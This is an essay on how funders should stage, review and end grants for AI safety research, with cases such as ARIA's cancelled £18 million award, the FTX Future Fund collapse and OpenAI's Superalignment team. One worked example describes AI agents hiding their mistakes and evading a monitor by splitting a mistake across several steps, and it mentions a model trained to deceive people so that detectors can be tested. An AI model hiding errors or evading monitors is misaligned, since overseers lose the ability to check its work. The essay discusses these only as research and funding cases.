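The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme has two stages. At the Department of Energy, a firm competes for about $150,000 and can apply nine months later for another $1 million. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) uses the department's rankings to compare firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one. The first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. It also increased patenting and revenue, and had larger effects on firms that were short of money.

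The only measurable effect of the larger second grant was a small increase in citation-weighted patents, according to Howell's summary in the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40% of the first-stage winners didn't apply for it, and a disproportionate number of those had raised venture capital. Firms were ineligible if they had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors. These rules excluded some of the firms that had made the most of the first grant, so the disappointing result may be due more to which firms applied than to what a second grant can do.

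A safety funder should therefore let a team change its agenda between stages. Safety teams have fewer investors to turn to, but if renewal is too slow or restrictive, their best researchers can take jobs at AI companies, and the funder would again be choosing among those who stayed. The case for small first grants applies less directly to safety research, since Howell measured commercial success and patents.

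Howell and her colleagues also found that winning a US Air Force competition raised a firm's chance of having the military adopt its technology if firms could propose their own ideas, but had no measurable effect if the topic was narrowly specified. This is another reason not to fix every milestone in advance when a team may understand the problem better than its funder.

### A decision rule

A safety funder could combine these findings in a rule that protects a team's funding at first and reviews it seriously later. No study has tested the whole rule. The protected period should depend on how long the team's central idea takes to test. A year may be enough for a team that builds detectors, while a theorist may need three.

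During this period the funder reads drafts and gives advice but doesn't end support over a failed experiment. It can still act if the team misuses money, abandons the work or causes serious harm.

At the end of each stage, the funder asks what the team has learned. The team compares its results with its original predictions, explains what it now believes, and says which questions the next stage would answer. The funder should also look at what the team tried. Manso notes that even imperfect information about someone's actions should affect their reward, and a grantmaker can get such information from research notes, code and abandoned drafts. A team that has done little work will struggle to fake these.

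An experiment fails when the idea behind it turns out to be wrong, but the team fails only when it can't design a test that would reveal this, hides the result, or carries on with the same plan regardless.

Having no failed experiments can also be a warning sign. Bank of America once set a target failure rate of 30% for a team testing new services in its branches, but only 10% of the tests failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the team might lose acceptance within the bank if too many failed. An AI safety team whose experiments all succeed may likewise have avoided riskier ones for fear of losing support.

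| Decision | When it makes sense | What the funder pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The idea remains promising, and the next stage would answer an important question | The next stage |
| Redirect | The idea failed, but the team tested it well | A first test of a new idea |
| Pause | Decisive evidence should arrive soon, such as an outside replication | Salaries until a fixed date, with no expansion |
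| Stop | The team learned little despite a fair chance, or the work is likely to do more harm than good | An exit grant, which gives the team time to find other money or close in good order |

A pause needs a firm end date, because a funder that keeps extending it has created another soft budget constraint.

### Two teams at the gate

Imagine an empirical team that has spent $2 million on a monitor for AI agents that hide their mistakes. It wants $18 million to expand, but the monitor missed most of the mistakes in a blind test. As in the earlier worked example, suppose one team in five is productive at the start, and that 80% of productive teams and 20% of unproductive ones get a good result by this point. The bad result lowers the chance that this team is productive from 20% to about 6%. If a productive team's work is worth $100 million, the expansion is worth about $6 million on average,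 far less than it costs.

The funder should refuse the $18 million, but it still has to decide whether to keep funding the team. Suppose the researchers found that agents can evade any monitor of this type by splitting a mistake across several steps, and they have an idea for a monitor that follows whole tasks. The experiment failed but the team is good, so another $2 million to test the new idea would be reasonable. If the researchers instead tuned the monitor to their own examples and can't explain why it failed elsewhere, the funder should stop funding the team.

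Two theorists are looking for a definition of goals that would leave an AI system indifferent to being switched off. They have spent $3 million over three years, have no theorem, and want $3 million for three more. Suppose only 30% of productive theory teams have an impressive result by this stage, while 10% of unproductive teams have something that looks like one. The lack of a result then lowers the chance that this team is productive only slightly, from 20% to 16%. If another $3 million would be enough to finish the work, and success is again worth $100 million, continuing is worth about $16 million on average.

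Nobody has measured these rates for theoretical teams, so the funder also needs an expert to examine the theorists' work. If they have tried five definitions, found a counterexample to each, and noticed that all five fail for the same reason, that would be a good case for continuing. If they have spent three years polishing a single definition and nobody has seriously looked for a counterexample, the funder could pause the grant for three months and pay an outside mathematician to look for one.

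### Stopping because the work does harm

A venture investor can lose only the money invested, but a bad safety grant can leave the world worse off, as ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* points out. The fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI, is particularly concerned about research that significantly speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous systems look safe. A team could do either and still meet every milestone. For example, a tool that finds a model's reasoning errors may help developers correct them and build a more capable model.

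In the worked example, passing an unproductive team wastes $18 million. If the team's finished work would instead do $50 million of damage, passing it costs $68 million. Ordinary milestones make this worse because the teams most likely to finish harmful work are also the most likely to pass.

The funder should therefore assess harm separately from progress. At ARM Fund, grantmakers score applications from −5 to +5, and an application passes if its average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. If four grantmakers gave +5 and one gave −5 because of a serious danger, the average would be 3, which could be enough to pass. The fund says it also tries to screen out grants with large downside risks, but a funder relying on the average alone could miss them.

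Letting any one judge veto a grant for possible harm would block too many projects, since almost any improvement in reliability also makes AI more useful. A judge who objects should explain what harm they expect and what evidence would reveal it. The funder can then have someone compare models with and without the team's method on ordinary tasks, and ask how soon AI companies would have found the method anyway. If companies would have found it within two months, stopping the team would prevent little harm.

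RLHF, the training method that made chatbots both better behaved and more useful, shows how difficult it can be to decide whether to keep funding a line of research. A funder worried about speeding up AI might have stopped supporting RLHF early, and people in the field still disagree about whether stopping that research would have made the world safer.

Serious harm should be grounds for ending a grant even during the protected first period. But researchers who expect to lose their jobs for reporting a danger have a reason to keep quiet. The funder can promise in advance to give a team an exit grant or money for a different agenda if it reports harm from its own work. Sometimes withholding a dangerous detail from publication is enough, and the rest of the research can continue.

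### Patience when powerful AI may be near

HHMI's advantage took four or five years to appear, and some safety funders doubt they have that long. Suppose research is useful only if it is finished before powerful AI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 5% a year, a one-year project has a 95% chance of finishing in time and a five-year project has a 77% chance. At 30% a year, those chances fall to 70% and 17%. To be the better choice, the five-year project then has to be more than four times as valuable as the one-year project, compared with about 1.2 times at 5%.

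A short deadline also reduces the value of exploration. Manso points out that experimenting is more valuable when people have longer to use what they learn. Pauses do more harm, since six months may be a large part of the time left. The money saved by stopping a team may also be worth less, because another team would have to be ready to use it almost at once.

Even if powerful AI is only a few years away, quick research isn't automatically better, because its results may not carry over to much stronger models. With AI's help, a theoretical project that would once have taken five years might also now take one or two, so a funder should update its estimate of how long the work will take as well as when powerful AI will arrive.

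Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can also be wrong. If funders drop all slow projects because they expect it in three years, and it takes ten, they will have lost years of work that would have been ready in time. A funder that considers both dates plausible could reserve part of its budget for five-year projects and promise not to end them just because forecasts change.

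## How support is withdrawn, and what happens to the team

A funder that has promised five years of support can still withdraw early for reasons unrelated to the research. A team that met every milestone then runs out of money, like a team that failed, but it has a much stronger case for funding from someone else.

### Why funders withdraw

A team may lose support because it misses its milestones, or because the funder changes its strategy and no longer wants the work, however well it is going. Support can also end because a donor leaves a whole field, the money disappears, or the organisation that distributes it closes.

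Most of the theory of staged funding is about missed milestones, but there seems to be no public case in AI safety of a funder announcing that it was ending a grant because the team had missed one. The closest cases are refusals to give more funding, as with the Center for AI Policy. AI Safety Camp, which brings new researchers together to work on projects, also failed to get funding. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, people disagreed about whether surveys of satisfied former participants showed much about the camp's value.

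Funders announce the grants they make but seldom the ones they decline to renew, and few of their agreements contain a research milestone that a team could clearly miss. Neither Resolution's grant nor the Alignment Project's monthly payments depend on reaching one. A lack of reported failures therefore doesn't mean that safety teams rarely fail. A funder can let a disappointing grant expire without explaining why. That spares the team some embarrassment, but other funders can't learn from the decision or check whether ending support was a mistake.

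### ARIA's cancelled £18 million award

The best-documented withdrawal resulted from a change of strategy. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It originally aimed to make powerful AI usable in places such as power grids by putting a "gatekeeper" around it. Experts would write a mathematical model of the grid and specify what counted as safe, and the AI's plans would go ahead only with strong evidence, ideally a proof, that they met the specification.

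ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning for this. ARIA wanted AI models that could help experts write the mathematical models, reason about them consistently and verify that a plan was safe. Because such abilities could also be dangerous, the nonprofit would need unusually strong security and a board accountable to the public interest.

ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £1 million in total to up to five teams. Each team would have one or two people working full-time for three and a half months on a bid for the £18 million award. Teams could also have at least two 90-minute meetings with David Dalrymple, the programme's director, and Yoshua Bengio, its scientific director. ARIA said it wanted to help more teams write a thorough bid and to reduce the risk of that award. It also warned that it had a high bar and might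 "choose to fund zero teams".

ARIA wrote in June that it had funded "a handful of teams", which probably means three to five. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), a quarterly record of its spending, lists two three-month Safeguarded AI agreements from July that fit the scheme, one for £99,975 with the Manufacturing Technology Centre and one for £106,750 with Recursive Safeguarding. The record doesn't show which part of the programme they belong to, so the match is an inference. If it is right and five teams received similar sums, ARIA spent only about half of the £1 million.

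The bids took a lot of work. The June call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for 30 to 50 pages, with up to 10 on the research and up to 40 on how the organisation would govern, finance and protect itself. Bidders also needed at least £3.6 million in pledges from other funders, payable if they won, and would ideally provide letters from people who had agreed to join them. Anyone eligible could bid by 1 October, including teams that had received no money to prepare.

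ARIA then abandoned the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had wanted the new organisation to develop would soon arrive anyway. When he told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the bidders, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

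Dalrymple said the decision came very close to the application deadline, so ARIA may have made it weeks before the public heard the reasons. He didn't say in the interview when the bidders found out, or mention any payment to them beyond the preparatory money.

This worked well as staged funding. ARIA spent at most £1 million before deciding whether to spend another £18 million, and it used information that arrived in the meantime. Choosing a winner just because the teams had worked hard would have been a poor use of public money. The teams also knew they might get nothing, although they probably expected ARIA to judge their bids first.

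The bidders might have supplied useful evidence about the decision. ARIA had asked them to choose measures of progress and predict how those would change over two years because of their own work and because of general improvements in AI. If a team expected most of the change to come from general improvements, that would have supported Dalrymple's reasoning. A team that expected otherwise might have had a good argument, but ARIA ended the selection without comparing the answers.

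His forecast about AI's abilities looks sound a year later, now that AI models can easily produce proofs that software can check. But four-fifths of each bid could be about the organisation, and better AI models don't by themselves create a secure nonprofit with a trustworthy board. In May 2026, Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as programme director, gave another reason for the change. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, that early international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA would concentrate on making society more resilient.

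Ammann also wrote that ARIA had moved the £18 million to the programme's software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Much of that money probably appears in ARIA's spending records. Its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists increases for April to June of £5.69 million for HASH, £3.21 million for Galois, £1.71 million for Ink & Switch and £1.23 million for two related Topos organisations. One of the Topos organisations had also received a £0.60 million increase in January, according to ARIA's record for the previous quarter.

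These increases add up to about £12.4 million, but they can't all be traced to the cancelled award. ARIA doesn't list which programme paid for each increase, and it omits any worth less than half of the original contract. HASH also has a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, which may account for some of its money. Still, all five organisations already had ARIA contracts in this field, and neither of the two probable bidders is on the list. A team can survive a change of strategy more easily if the funder already pays it for other work.

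ARIA later cancelled a second competition, for applications of gatekeepers to physical systems such as energy networks. Teams with first-stage projects lost the chance of a larger award. This time, however, ARIA told them that they could finish those projects on schedule, and that it was considering extensions for a few that had made "exceptional progress", according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

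ARIA has since opened a rolling competition for cybersecurity software with machine-checked proofs, where teams work in eight-week cycles. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it may make no awards in a given review, pause the competition or close it early. Bidders for the £18 million could apply if they have the right skills, but an organisation planned around training AI models would have to be redesigned around different work.

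### Other withdrawals, 2022 to 2025

The FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, some of them for AI safety. On 10 November its staff resigned together. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

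Some organisations also gave back money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Milestones and reviews of their work could not have protected these organisations, because the risk came from the source of the money.

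The collapse also affected teams that had never applied to the fund. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees in its fields who had lost funding, but it paused most new commitments on long-term risks while it decided how much to raise its standards. With less money available for the same work, a project that would have won a grant in October might have been rejected in December.

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz do much of their giving, announced that it would stop funding several areas within Open Philanthropy's existing fields, though it still had plenty of money. People who worked in the affected areas said these included the possible moral standing of AI systems and some efforts to build the AI safety community. Moskovitz explained that he and Tuna had limited attention as well as limited money, and didn't want to be responsible for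 so many subjects.

Open Philanthropy could still recommend such work to other donors, but few of them could replace Good Ventures. That November, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, told its readers it could no longer get money from Good Ventures and needed about $3 million for the coming year. A team in this position can't win its funder back by doing better research, so the funder can help most by giving it time to find other funding.

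In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's situation, that the team had never received the promised share.

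OpenAI's promise was hard to enforce because it had no public schedule. The company could have delivered very little in the first year and still claimed that the rest would follow. If it had promised a set amount of computing power by the end of each quarter, the team could have shown that it was late. The promise was also smaller than it sounded because it was a share of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and a total of 500 a year later, the whole promise would have been worth 20 units, or 4% of the new total.

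The AI Safety Fund kept its money and continued to support research after losing its administrator. AI companies and philanthropists had set it up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, then took over, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The same announcement named 11 new projects that had received more than $5 million in total.

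The fund became less independent and probably narrower. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which now manages this fund for research on the risks of their products. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". A team with a broad or slow agenda may therefore have lost a possible funder without being refused.

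### What withdrawal does to a team

American universities provide good evidence that researchers leave when funding becomes uncertain. Wei Yang Tham and colleagues linked tax and census records to university payrolls to study what happened when the National Institutes of Health renewed a laboratory's main grant more than 30 days late. In laboratories with only one such grant, the delay made people three percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to no longer be working in the United States. Those who stayed in the country earned about 20% less than people whose funding continued without a break.

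These laboratories eventually got their money, so a permanent withdrawal would presumably do more damage. Safety researchers may find other work more easily, since AI companies want many of the same skills. That makes a withdrawal less painful for them but also gives them a reason to leave as soon as they hear a rumour. No study seems to have measured how quickly safety teams shrink after bad news. The Superalignment team isn't a clear example, because its leaders' departure helped to end it.

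It is less clear that other funders treat a withdrawal as a verdict on the team. Some defer to other people's opinions, as a Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender did about the Center for AI Policy. But after hearing that AI Safety Camp had failed to get funding, a former participant gave it €5,000 because the refusal "seemed insane". Howell concluded that the Department of Energy's grants had helped firms by paying for prototypes and not by certifying the firms' quality, which suggests that investors can sometimes disregard a funder's decision.

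A funder that withdraws without saying why can do harm even if other funders reason sensibly. In the worked example, a team that loses its funder to a change of strategy still has a 20% chance of being productive, so another funder should value its second stage at $20 million and pay the $18 million it costs. A team that fails the decent gate has only about a 6% chance of being productive. If the new funder can't tell which has happened and thinks the two are equally likely, it will estimate the chance at 13%, value the second stage at $13 million and refuse both teams.

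Unfinished results can disappear too, though they are hard to count. ARIA's bidders may have written some of the most detailed plans yet for governing a secure AI safety laboratory. ARIA told them they could publish their answers on governance, but a disappointed team has little reason to spend another month preparing them for publication. The Superalignment team published a paper and code in December 2023 on training strong models with weaker supervisors, so Wen and colleagues at Anthropic could give the same problem to their AI agents even though the people who wrote the paper no longer work together.

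The claim that safety teams with only one funder avoid risky work is mostly conjecture. Ederer and Manso showed in a laboratory experiment that the threat of early termination reduces exploration, and a team with no alternative funder has more to fear from termination. But a team might feel safer with one patient funder than with four that each want different results. Testing the claim would require comparing what similar teams tried before and after they gained a second funder, and nobody has published such a comparison.

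### An orderly ending

A funder can prevent some of this damage by agreeing at the start on the terms for ending a grant, most importantly the notice period. ARIA's timetables show how long a team might need to replace its income. ARIA allowed about twelve weeks between opening applications and signing agreements for its small preparatory grants, and nearly six months for the £18 million award. Three months' notice is therefore enough for one quick application, if a suitable competition has just opened. Some staff also need notice for legal reasons, since a researcher on an American H-1B visa generally has at most 60 days after a job ends to find another employer or leave the country.

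A funder that decides early can give a team notice at no extra cost. If it reviews a twelve-month grant in month nine, a team that doesn't pass still has three months of money, though the funder sees only nine months of work. If the funder decides at the end of the grant, or wants to give the team more time, it has to pay for an exit grant.

A team of ten might spend $250,000 a month, with $180,000 going on pay, $50,000 on computing and $20,000 on rent and administration. At that rate, three months would cost $750,000 and six months $1.5 million. Lawyers, accountants and data storage might cost another $50,000. Three people have to stay until the end to finish the handover, and an extra month's pay for each would cost $54,000.

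Spending should fall as people find jobs and experiments end. Suppose that with three months' notice, computing costs drop to $15,000 a month after the first month and three people leave after the second. Suppose that with six months' notice, computing costs drop after the second month, four people leave after the third, and another three leave after the fifth.

| Cost | Three months' notice | Six months' notice |
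|---|---|---|
| Normal spending for the whole period | $750,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Legal work, accounts and data storage | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra pay for three people who stay to the end | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| Savings on pay as people leave | −$54,000 | −$270,000 |
| Savings on computing | −$70,000 | −$140,000 |
| **Exit grant** | **$730,000** | **$1,194,000** |

The second three months add only $464,000 because the team shrinks. A team that finds a new funder halfway through could return the remaining money, or keep it if the first funder agrees.

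The right length for an exit grant depends on why the funder is leaving. If the team has done nothing wrong, a fresh review by another funder with a decent gate is worth about $10.2 million on average in the worked example. An exit grant of $730,000 would be worthwhile if it raised the team's chance of getting that review by just over seven percentage points. For a team that has already failed one decent gate, the same review is worth only about $0.5 million, because most such teams are unproductive, so a second chance alone doesn't justify the exit grant even if the team is certain to get one.

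A funder that changes its strategy should usually offer six months of exit funding. After a missed milestone, three months will often be enough, and the main reason to fund them is to preserve what the team has learned. The $730,000 exit grant is roughly what the team spends in three months of normal work, so it saves as much as it cost if a clear account of the failure keeps another team of the same size from spending three months on the same failed approach. Exit grants may also help with recruitment, since people are more likely to leave a secure job for a risky project if they know they won't suddenly lose their income.

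The funder should put its reason in writing and let the team show the letter to others, so that a team that lost its grant for reasons unrelated to its work can prove it. The funder could write, for example, "We are closing our hardware programme. This team met its milestones, and we would otherwise have renewed its grant." If the team missed a milestone, the letter should say which one and by how much, and the team should be able to attach a reply. Some teams will prefer to keep a harsh letter private, and other funders will judge for themselves what that means.

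The funder should set a separate deadline for a final report and tie part of the exit grant to it, for example by holding back $50,000 until the team releases the report. The funder should pay this money whatever the results are. The report should describe what the team expected, what it tried and why it stopped, including experiments too incomplete for a journal. It will be much better if the people who ran those experiments write it before they start new jobs.

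The team also has to decide who will keep its code, data and trained models. These are of little use if nobody maintains them, so the team should name another group willing to run the code once before the original staff leave. A model deliberately trained to deceive people could be valuable for testing detectors, but the team may want to give it to an organisation that can control access instead of putting it online.

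People are harder to transfer, because they choose where to go. The funder can introduce them to its other grantees and let them take equipment or unspent computing credits with them. When Open Philanthropy ended its own criminal justice reform programme in 2021, it gave $50 million over three and a half years to Just Impact, a new organisation led by the staff who had run the programme. They could keep using their knowledge of the field and had time to find other donors. A safety funder leaving a whole research area could do the same for its grantmakers.

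None of these arrangements helps if the funder has collapsed. An exit grant promised by the FTX Future Fund, for example, would have gone unpaid. A team can protect itself better by asking for the exit money at the start and keeping it in a separate reserve. For a ten-person team, a $730,000 reserve would take up a large part of a $2 million first grant, but two founders would need far less. The reserve could still be at risk if a court later orders the team to return the original grant, so money from a second, unrelated funder is safer.
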